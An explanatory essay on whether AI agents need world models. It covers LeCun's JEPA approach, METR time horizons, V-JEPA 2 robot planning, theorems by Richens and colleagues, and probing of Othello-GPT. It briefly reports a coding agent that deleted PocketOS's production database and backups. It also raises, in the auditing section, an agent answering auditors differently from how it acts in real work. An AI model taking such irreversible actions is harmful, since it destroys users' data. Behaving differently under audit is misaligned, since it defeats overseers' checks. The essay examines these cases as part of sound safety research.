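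Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had a different reason to doubt that agents need models. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, sensing how things are now rather than relying on a stored model that can be wrong or out of date. Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that each connected sensing to action. The lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, and higher layers made it wander or head for distant places. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed when something broke a beam between the fingers, so Herbert didn't have to predict exactly where the can would be.

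This works when the robot can observe what it needs to know in time and can recover from a wrong move. A terminal agent can often follow Brooks's advice by listing the contents of a folder instead of guessing at them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could have checked which copy its command would affect. But that check is only useful to an agent that has some idea of what deletion does, because the agent can't observe the effect until the files are gone.

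### Where the predictions come from

An agent doesn't have to learn the model it uses to make predictions. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of chess, and control engineers often know the equations that describe their machines. A terminal agent can sometimes use the computer itself to predict a command's effects, because many commands have a "dry run" option that lists what they would change without changing it. LeCun's argument for learning the model is much stronger for agents that act in a kitchen or on a street, where nobody can write down all the rules.

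His claim that language models lack a model of the world is harder to assess. According to The News International's summary, he thinks they predict the most likely next word and imitate the structure of language without knowing facts. But a network's training task doesn't settle what it must learn to do that task well. The training text includes commands followed by their output and stories in which actions have effects, so a model that has learned something about consequences will predict the next token better. Researchers have looked inside the networks to find out whether language models have learned this.

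### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun also has an argument that text generation itself is unreliable. As Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* puts it, language models predict one token at a time, so their errors accumulate exponentially. Suppose that each token has an independent probability e of being wrong and that one wrong token ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

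P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token output has no errors 37% of the time, and a 500-token output only 0.7% of the time. Reasoning models can write 10,000 tokens before they answer. The probability of no errors at that length would be about 2 in 10⁴⁴, yet these models solve difficult problems. Either the error rate is far lower than 1% or the assumptions are wrong.

Both assumptions are doubtful. First, errors are not independent or evenly spread. Most tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are almost certain given the ones before them, while the choice of method for a proof can determine whether it succeeds. If a 500-token answer contains ten real choices, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens carry no risk, the answer is correct about 90% of the time.

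Second, a model can recover from a wrong token. If it has written 17 × 4 = 78, it can check the line and correct it to 68. Suppose the text has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 5% chance of recovering at each token. The probability of being on track then levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or about 83%, however long the text becomes.

The argument still applies to errors that the model doesn't notice and actions that nobody can undo, but planners have these problems too. A world model that uses its own predictions as input also accumulates errors, which is partly why the box-pushing robot failed. Planners limit these errors by acting, observing the result and planning again. A language-model agent does something similar when it reads the output of its last command.

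### How long a task can an agent complete?

If errors built up as quickly as the formula suggests, language-model agents would fail at long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

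METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in a March 2026 correction it lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks also differ from most jobs because they come with clear instructions and METR can usually score them automatically.

A system that fails half the time isn't reliable, and the horizon is much shorter if the standard is 80% success. In METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which used an earlier set of tasks, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

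These two figures allow a rough test of the error-accumulation argument. If the agent had the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, an 80% success rate at 27 minutes would imply a success rate of about 9% at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR estimated 50%, so success fell much more slowly with task length than it would at a constant error rate. This doesn't prove that errors don't accumulate within a task, because some tasks are much easier for the model than others of the same length, and that would also slow the decline.

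METR's results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that language-model agents can't do long tasks, but much weaker evidence against LeCun's claim that they aren't reliable. Like other test scores, the results don't show whether the agents predict the outcomes of their actions.

### Robot planning with V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of LeCun's approach on real robots. The researchers, including LeCun, first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict the representation of those parts. This stage did not teach the system the effects of actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network, which predicts the representation of the next frame from the representation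 of the current frame and a movement of the gripper.

To act, the robot needs a picture of the goal. It searches for the actions that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z is the representation of the present picture, s is the position of the gripper, P is the predicted representation after the actions, and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The program samples hundreds of candidate actions, keeps the best ones, samples more around them and repeats this several times. The robot makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

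Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training recordings. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates human demonstrations, after giving Octo further training on the same collection of recordings. The table shows the average success rates for the two laboratories, with ten trials of each task.

| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
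|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

This is good evidence that prediction can help a robot in an unfamiliar room, although the researchers tested the planner against only one imitation policy. Predicting representations also made planning faster than generating video. When the researchers planned with Cosmos, a video-generation model, each action took four minutes to compute, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place tasks.

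However, the robot didn't look far ahead. In the comparison with Cosmos, both systems planned a single movement at a time, of at most about 13 centimetres. For picking up and placing an object, the researchers did the long-range planning themselves by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination. The system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well, because the network has to infer from the picture which way the robot's axes point. They write that longer plans are difficult partly because errors in the model's own predictions accumulate, and partly because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

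### When does a JEPA recover the true state?

A planner's predictions are useful only if its representation contains the right variables. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA, a simplified version of JEPA, recovers these variables under certain conditions. LeJEPA is trained to give similar representations to related observations, such as neighbouring video frames. It is also trained to make the representations as a whole follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in every direction, which prevents collapse.

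Suppose that the true state z consists of independent Gaussian variables, and that each changes from one observation to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. The theorem says that the best possible encoder then outputs Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. In other words, it recovers the true variables except for the choice of axes.

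The proof works because curved features are less stable over time than linear ones. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature of the state has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value, a purely quadratic feature 0.81, and a purely cubic feature about 0.73. Training rewards representations that stay similar over time, so mixing in curved features worsens the score. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the recovered representation is as good as planning with the true variables if the cost function doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Distance to a goal is one such function.

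The theorem also has a strict converse, which says that among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by adding noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones. The researchers tested the effect of non-Gaussian variables on a simulated two-joint arm. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, the true angles explained 95% of the variation in the representation. When they used recordings of a trained agent moving the arm towards goals, the figure never exceeded 50%, though in the best setting a linear readout still recovered about 80% of the variation in each joint. Plans made with this second encoder moved the arm along longer paths.

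A learning agent that is good at its job visits a narrow range of states, so its experience falls outside the theorem's conditions. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk. Joint angles are difficult however the data is collected, because they wrap around after a full turn, and *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the uniqueness of the Gaussian does not carry over to all such variables.

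The theorem also leaves out actions. It covers the state and how it drifts by itself, and Klindt and colleagues say a model of what actions do must still be learned. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that a model can predict accurately without recovering the causal states behind what it observes, and gives conditions under which a modified training objective does recover them.

### Brittle predictions

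Current world models also fail after changes that should not matter. Maes and colleagues changed the colours in the simulator, but not the physics, and had LeWorldModel push the T-shaped block again. Its success rate fell from 50.8% with the original colours to 12% when they changed the pusher's colour and 6% when they changed the background's. These figures shouldn't be mixed with those from their main comparison, where LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts.

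The size of the prediction error was a poor guide to whether an attempt would succeed. The researchers recorded the errors in 256 attempts in each of four settings, from familiar to very unfamiliar, and the errors in successful and failed attempts largely overlapped. A low average error may hide a mistake about the one thing that matters, such as whether the pusher is touching the block.

Another planner, TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12% of attempts at the block task when it learned only from a fixed set of recordings. Maes and colleagues suspect that it chose actions unlike those in the recordings and predicted their outcomes wrongly. Planning makes such errors more likely, because a search for the actions with the best predicted outcomes will also find actions whose outcomes the model overrates.

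### Is such an agent safe by design?

AMI says that its systems will be "controllable and safe". LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that agents of this kind, which he calls objective-driven, are safe by construction, because they can only look for actions that satisfy their objectives, and designers can include guardrails among those objectives. He laid the basis for this argument in the 2022 paper. The intrinsic cost determines the agent's basic goals, and LeCun says it must be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour.

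The design has an advantage over a language-model agent. Engineers can inspect the cost function, and a program can examine a plan and its predicted results before the agent acts. But safety then depends on the cost function and all of its inputs.

The designers have to think of the harms in advance. If the coffee robot is penalized for collisions and spills but not for blocking a fire exit, it will stop in front of the exit whenever that is quicker. They also depend on the agent's predictions being accurate. A rule against deleting production data would not have stopped the PocketOS agent if the agent did predict that its command would affect only a staging copy, because the predicted outcome would not have broken the rule.

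The cost function also needs the relevant facts from a learned representation, but the encoder may have dropped them as unpredictable. *DSReg* (2026) notes that even in the ideal case of the LeJEPA theorem, each number in the representation may mix several true variables. A cost function that penalizes overheating a motor would then need a learned component to extract the temperature, and that component could be wrong even though the cost function itself never changes.

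An immutable cost can also lose its influence. In LeCun's formula, the total cost of a state is

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

where the ICᵢ are the fixed intrinsic costs, the TCⱼ are the learned costs from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ for each task. Suppose it lowers the weight on skidding from 1 to 0.1. The skid now costs 0.8 instead of 8, so the direct route across the wet floor costs 1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0 = 1.8, less than the 3 for going round. The robot crosses the wet floor, although nobody has touched the intrinsic cost.

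Finally, in Mode-1 the agent acts on habit, without using the cost function to evaluate the result. A habit learned from safe plans may become unsafe when the surroundings change. Designers could require the agent to predict and evaluate the result of every habitual action before taking it, but the agent would then lose some of the speed it gains from habits.

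## Theorems on whether capable agents contain world models

An agent can do one job well without predicting anything, but pursuing many different goals may require it to learn what its actions do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim. In their setting, an observer who sees how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can calculate roughly what each action does in each state. The agent's policy therefore contains a world model, even if nobody built one into it. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but the newer title fits the result better because the proof concerns the information in a policy, not what the agent does with it.

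### The agents and worlds in the theorem

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must never change, the agent must always see the full state, and it must be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The three-room building with the sticky door meets these conditions, but it would not if one of the doors locked permanently behind the robot.

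The agent receives a goal along with its observations, and its policy turns both into an action. For simplicity, Richens and colleagues assume that the policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are chains of these, such as "eventually reach the office, then be in the store-room at the next step". The number of subgoals in the chain is the **goal depth**, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a broken machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to choose the option more likely to work.

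The theorem also requires a degree of competence, which the **failure rate** δ measures. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

If the best possible policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. A competent agent can therefore still fail often at goals that even the best policy often fails to achieve. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

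### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose an observer wants to know how likely the robot is to get through the sticky door, but can't try the door or look inside the robot. The true probability is 0.8. The observer gives the robot, which is standing in the hall, a goal with two alternatives:

- move left first, then make five attempts at the door and get through at least r times
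- move right first, then make five attempts at the door and get through fewer than r times

The robot returns to the office between attempts and has no time limit. It can't affect how often the door sticks, so the only decision that matters is its first move, which commits it to one of the alternatives. To succeed as often as possible, it must choose the likelier one. The observer repeats the question with different values of r.

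| r | Chance of at least r successes | Chance of fewer than r | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 0.03% | Left |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Left |
| 3 | 94.2% | 5.8% | Left |
| 4 | 73.7% | 26.3% | Left |
| 5 | 32.8% | 67.2% | Right |

The robot chooses "at least r" up to r = 4 and then switches. Dividing 4 by the five attempts gives an estimate of 0.8. This is exactly right partly by luck, because the robot would have made the same choices for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87. More attempts narrow the range.

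An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but only when the two alternatives are about equally likely. With δ = 0.1, the robot can choose the less likely one only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other. None of the pairs in the table is that close, so the robot would have to make the same choices as a perfect agent.

The observer needs only the robot's opening move in each case, so the robot doesn't have to carry out the attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole transition function. Each attempt adds two subgoals to the chain (try the door from the office, then get the required result), and the opening move adds one, so five attempts require a goal depth of 11 and N attempts require 2N + 1.

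### How accurate the recovered model is

Theorem 1 limits the error of the estimate P̂ for a transition whose true probability is P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent has δ = 0.1 and is competent up to depth 11, the error for a transition that happens half the time is at most √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, which is a nearly useless bound. At depth 101, the bound is about 0.07. Halving the bound takes goals about four times as deep.

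The bound is weak for rare effects, even at depth 101. When P = 0.01, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent knows the effect can happen at all. The procedure would recover a probability of 0 even from a perfect agent. Over 50 attempts, a 1% effect fails to appear 61% of the time, so the agent should always choose "fewer than r", even for r = 1. A perfect agent's choice would change only with 69 attempts or more. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited competence or short horizons need to learn only the more common transitions. This describes many useful agents reasonably well, but the effects they may miss include some of the most harmful ones, such as a command that corrupts a disk one time in a hundred.

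The formula also seems to apply to very poor agents. With δ = 0.9, an agent may have as little as a tenth of the best possible chance at each goal. If this held up to depth 10,001, the error for P = 0.5 would be at most about 0.02. Such agents probably do not exist. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is less than perfect and acts only on the present state and the goal, then no failure rate below 1 holds for all goals once they are deep enough. Small weaknesses can multiply over a long chain of subgoals, much as errors do in LeCun's argument about tokens.

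This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which applies at whatever depth the agent can manage. For each transition, the proof also requires competence at only about n either-or goals like those in the table, so the agent can fail at all other goals.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At depth 1, the denominator in the formula is zero, so the bound is useless. A better proof would not fix this, because Theorem 2 shows that even if an agent is perfect at goals it must achieve with its very next action, its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

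Suppose the robot can push or kick the door and has to get through immediately. If it pushes, the observer learns only that pushing is at least as likely to work as kicking. The two probabilities could be 0.8 and 0.3, 0.02 and 0.01, or equal. In a world where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so no set of choices can rule out such a world.

An agent of this kind needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, but not how likely the action is to work. An observer can learn more from deeper goals because they allow the transition's probability to be compared with different success rates, such as four out of five or 30 out of 50.

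### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of experience, and then recovered the agents' world models with a simplified version of the algorithm. With goals of depth 100, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.156 after 500 steps of experience and 0.032 after 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 hardly changed these figures.

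All the agents failed some goals completely, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing about them. The recovery worked anyway because their average failure rate was low. The theorem's condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in small worlds.

However, the agents were model-based. Each one had estimated the transition probabilities from its wandering and used them to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models, which may explain why deeper goals stopped helping. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability near 0.2 from 100 tries is typically wrong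 by about 0.03.

### Random choices and hidden states

Language models usually sample their tokens at random, and most agents see only part of their surroundings. The original theorem excludes both cases. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to cover them.

With a random policy, the observer has to look at which opening move the agent is more likely to make. The failure rate must now be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker, with the maximum error rising from 0.07 to 0.12 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101.

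The extension to hidden states is harder to believe, because it implies that even an agent for which all rooms look identical must know the probabilities of moving between them. Cifuentes explains that this follows from how the goals are defined. The goals refer to the rooms themselves, not to what the agent sees, and have no time limit, so the agent can make its opening move and then wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely, and may never find out whether it succeeded.

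The result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent sees. In a building where everything looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the rooms. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false. These restrictions are serious in practice, because people usually want a task finished by some deadline and judge it by what they can observe.

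Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. For a goal like "25 successes in 50 attempts", the original proof treats each possible order of successes and failures as a separate alternative, which makes about 126 trillion alternatives. The new proof needs goals with only two alternatives, such as "get through the door r times in a row" or "fail to get through s times in a row". For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 1/2, the error also shrinks faster with depth n, roughly in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n. An observer can therefore recover an agent's world model even if the agent can't handle extremely complicated goals.

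### New surroundings instead of new goals

All these results vary the goal while keeping the world fixed, as when the robot's charger is moved. An earlier theorem covers changes to the world itself, such as swapping the doors. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that continues to perform well under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If the agent is perfect, the model it has learned is the true causal model. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan have extended the result to sequential decisions.

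A causal model contains more than transition probabilities. Suppose a robot looks after a greenhouse and sees the air temperature and a thermometer reading at every step. When it turns on the heater, both go up. The robot can plan well using the probabilities of the next two values, without knowing which one affects the other. But if somebody warms the thermometer with their hand, the robot needs to know the causal direction to predict that the air won't get warmer.

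Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent that meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem may therefore be unreliable when its environment changes. It could contain an accurate model of the building it was trained in and still turn the wrong way after the doors have been swapped.

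### How much a single reward reveals

Most agents in reinforcement learning maximise one reward and don't receive thousands of different goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures what an observer can learn about the world from such an agent's policy. If the observer initially considers all possible transition functions equally likely, then discovering which policy is optimal provides

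|S| log₂ |A| bits

of information, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state, as long as it isn't the same in every state.

For a world with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to log₂ 5²⁰, or about 46 bits. A deterministic policy picks one of five actions in each of the 20 states, so there are 5²⁰ possible policies, about 95 trillion. Each is the best one in an equal share of the possible worlds.

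These 46 bits are far less information than a world model contains. The transition function of such a world has 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently (100 combinations of state and action, with 19 free numbers each), so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. A table that lists one habitual action for each state also holds 46 bits. An optimal policy for one reward therefore contains some information about the world, but too little for an observer to predict much about what happens after each action. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the observer can learn more because the goals vary, and each new goal provides another choice to learn from.

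### The good regulator theorem

Researchers who think agents need models often cite a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A thermostat and a pilot keeping a plane level are both regulators in this sense.

Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than the slogan suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that keeps the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed response as a model, but the response can be the same in every state. A cellar heater left permanently on low would count as a model of the cellar, although nobody could use it to predict the temperature.

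*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives a stronger version, in which the regulator behaves as if it first worked out the relevant facts about the system and then chose its response based on them. This doesn't establish that the regulator works anything out internally. The 2025 theorem has the same limitation, but it does recover something that predicts what will happen next.

### Whether this settles the dispute

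Richens and colleagues think their result removes an important reason for avoiding world models. If a general agent will end up with one anyway, developers can't avoid the difficulty of learning it, so they might as well build it explicitly. On their conference poster, they summarise this as "No model-free path to AGI". They cite LeCun's design as an approach the theorem favours.

The theorem gives LeCun less support than this suggests. It rules out general agents whose policies contain no information about the effects of actions, so Brooks's advice to do without models can't work for agents this versatile. But it doesn't rule out model-free training. Richens and colleagues suggest that world models could emerge when an agent learns to do well at many tasks, which would explain how systems trained without an explicit model generalise to new tasks. If a language-model agent were competent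 enough to meet the theorem's conditions, it would contain a world model, contrary to what LeCun says. He could reply that no language-model agent is that competent, but then the theorem wouldn't show whether these agents contain world models.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not establish whether the agent plans with the model its policy contains. A large enough lookup table would satisfy the theorem too.

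A further objection is that the goals in the proof are close to being questions about probabilities. An agent that reliably picks the more likely of "at least 40 successes in 50" and "fewer than 40" is in effect judging whether the probability of success is above or below about 0.8, so it is not very surprising that its answers reveal the probability. Cifuentes similarly observes that the agent needs no skill at moving around the world to achieve these goals and only has to judge which outcome is more likely.

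The objection weakens the result but doesn't defeat it. Real tasks do involve such judgements, as when the maintenance robot has to decide whether a repair is likely enough to work. An agent that couldn't make them would not be fully general, but it could still be very useful. We don't know how many ordinary tasks an agent can do well without the detailed knowledge that the proof extracts. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but leave finding them to future work.

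### Does any language-model agent meet the conditions?

Neither Richens and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested a language model, and the usual measures of competence don't provide the numbers needed to apply the theorem. METR's time horizons, for example, are based on how often an agent succeeds, whereas δ compares the agent's success rate with that of the best possible policy, and nobody knows how often that policy would complete a difficult software task. A long task also isn't necessarily a deep goal, since an agent may take 100 steps to fix a bug without ever having to judge how often some command would succeed in 50 attempts.

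Average results on such tests may still be relevant. In the 20-state experiment, a low average failure rate was enough to recover a good world model, even though the worst-case rate was 1. If this carried over to much larger worlds, strong performance on a wide range of tasks would be indirect evidence of a world model. But the agents in the experiment had explicit models, so the result gives little reason to expect the same of a language model.

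A terminal also differs from the worlds in the theorem. Other users and automatic updates change how commands behave, so the transition probabilities aren't constant. The agent also can't see the machine's full state, only what its commands print. Cifuentes's extension covers hidden states in principle, but only for goals that are defined by the machine's true state and have no time limit.

The biggest difference is that some actions are irreversible. The proof requires the agent to be able to return to the same state and repeat the action dozens of times. An agent that has deleted a database and all its backups can't delete them again. So the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent must know what irreversible actions like this one do, even though prediction is most valuable for such actions. On a disposable copy of the machine, the agent could restore an earlier state as one of its available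 actions, but it couldn't do that on the real machine.

So the theorem gives a reason to expect agents to contain better world models as they become competent at longer and more varied tasks, but it does not prove that today's language-model agents have accurate models of the machines they work on. Whether a particular language model has one is an empirical question.

### Extracting a model to check an agent's plans

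Several proposals for making AI safe depend on an accurate world model, which people or programs could use to check the consequences of a plan before the agent carries it out. But agents may become capable in areas that people can't model themselves. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent instead. They point out that the extracted model should become more accurate as the agent becomes better at long tasks, which is when checking matters most.

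The present algorithm could not do this for a real system. The 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts per goal, an efficient search needs about six questions per combination, or 12,000 in total, which is manageable. But if 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state of a computer, there are more than a billion states and more than 10¹⁸ pairs of states for each command. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they need more scalable methods. An auditor might need far fewer questions if they asked only about the few commands in a particular plan.

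Rare harms would still be hard to detect. An auditor who recovered a probability of 0 for "this command corrupts the disk" would need to use very deep goals to tell whether the true probability was 0 or 1%. Even then, the answer would be reliable only if the agent was competent at that depth.

The guarantee also fails when the agent is wrong. Suppose a coding agent mistakes the production database for a staging copy, as the PocketOS agent reportedly did. Its choices would be wrong for any goal that depended on what the deletion affected, so it would not meet the competence condition. The extracted model could contain the same mistake, and the procedure would not warn the auditor. The same would happen if an agent answered the auditor's questions differently from how it acts in real work.

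Richens and colleagues describe a variation that deals with part of this problem. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, rather than that the agent succeeds in the real world. The algorithm then recovers the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. Before a deletion, an auditor who found that the agent expected only the staging copy to disappear could compare that belief with the server's actual configuration. But the auditor would have to assume that the agent has such beliefs and acts on them consistently, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out about language models.

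Lu and colleagues take the more cautious approach of certifying individual transitions instead of trying to recover a complete model. The auditor asks either-or questions about a transition and certifies it if the answers are consistent with its true probability. In their tests with goals of depth 100, this reduced the guaranteed maximum error from 5.31 percentage points, using Richens and colleagues' formula, to 0.67. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent collected a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when the task depended on certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it depended on uncertified ones. These agents, too, planned with explicit models learned from random exploration.

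Certification requires the auditor to already know the true probability, or to have a good estimate of it from a simulator or records. Such an auditor could check the plan directly, without the agent's model, but certification also shows which actions the agent understands well enough to plan with. Lu and colleagues make no claim about the uncertified transitions, because a failure there could come from a wrong model or from bad planning with a correct one. They also prove that behaviour alone can't replace the outside check. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, the same behaviour would always count as competent under some false model of the world, and an auditor who sees only the behaviour might recover that model instead.

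## Evidence of world models inside language models

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known argument that language models learn about the world and not just about language. In March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". What people write depends on what they think, want and do, so a program that predicts their writing well enough has to capture some of this. Suppose a training document records somebody creating three files, deleting one and listing the folder's contents. A model that has learned what deletion does will predict the two remaining names more reliably than one that has only learned which words tend to appear together.

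Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, disagrees. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he argues that language models imitate people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. He says they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, since the next token is what the model should say rather than how the world will respond. Patel objects that one can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton accepts that the model would answer correctly, but he doesn't count the answer as a real prediction, because the model wouldn't be surprised by a different reply and wouldn't change as a result.

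### Where Sutskever and Sutton disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what a model can learn from text. Sutton's distinction between what people say and what happens fits a conversation well but the folder listing less well, because a computer generated the listing. To predict the listing, the model has to predict how the computer responds, though it may do so with a shortcut that doesn't involve representing what deletion does.

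They also seem to mean different things by a world model. Sutton wants a system that compares its predictions with events and corrects itself. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his reason is that the world is far more complex than any agent, so the agent must keep updating its approximation. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while people use it, although new input can change what it writes next. A printed road map doesn't correct itself either, but people can still use it to predict where a road leads. Similarly, a network with fixed parameters can contain a world model in the sense used here, but the model may go out of date.

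Sutskever's argument depends on what counts as "well enough". In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of it for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. If a model allows exactly the valid next tokens at every step, it can produce exactly the sequences that are possible in that world. But a model that is nearly perfect at this may have learned nothing about the world. In their example, a variant of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

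### Probing and intervention

Since good predictions can come from a network that knows very little, researchers also examine its activations, using the same two methods as the Sokoban study. **Probing** reads a fact from them with a simple classifier. In the three-room building, a researcher could record the activations x while a model reads thousands of descriptions of the robot's moves, and label each record with the room the robot has reached. A linear probe learns one list of weights w for each room and picks the room with the highest score:

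score(room) = w(room) · x

If the probe also identifies the room in new descriptions, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. A complicated probe might work out the room from traces of the individual moves, even if the network hasn't done so. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and try the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, where it should do much worse.

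**Intervention** tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher changes the activations until the probe indicates "store-room" instead of "office", then lets the network finish its computation. If the network continues the text as though the robot were in the store-room, the altered information affects the output.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times after a player places it, so the state of the board is not obvious from a list of moves.

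In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on the board except the four centre squares, which are already occupied when the game starts. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

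The first version's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions and the second's in 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another version after removing all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.02% of positions in games that began with that move.

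They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong at each network's best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did badly because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc's label therefore switches each turn, which a weighted sum can't easily account for. Linear probes trained on the relative labels can recover the board, and the researchers could control the network's moves by adding or subtracting the corresponding numbers.

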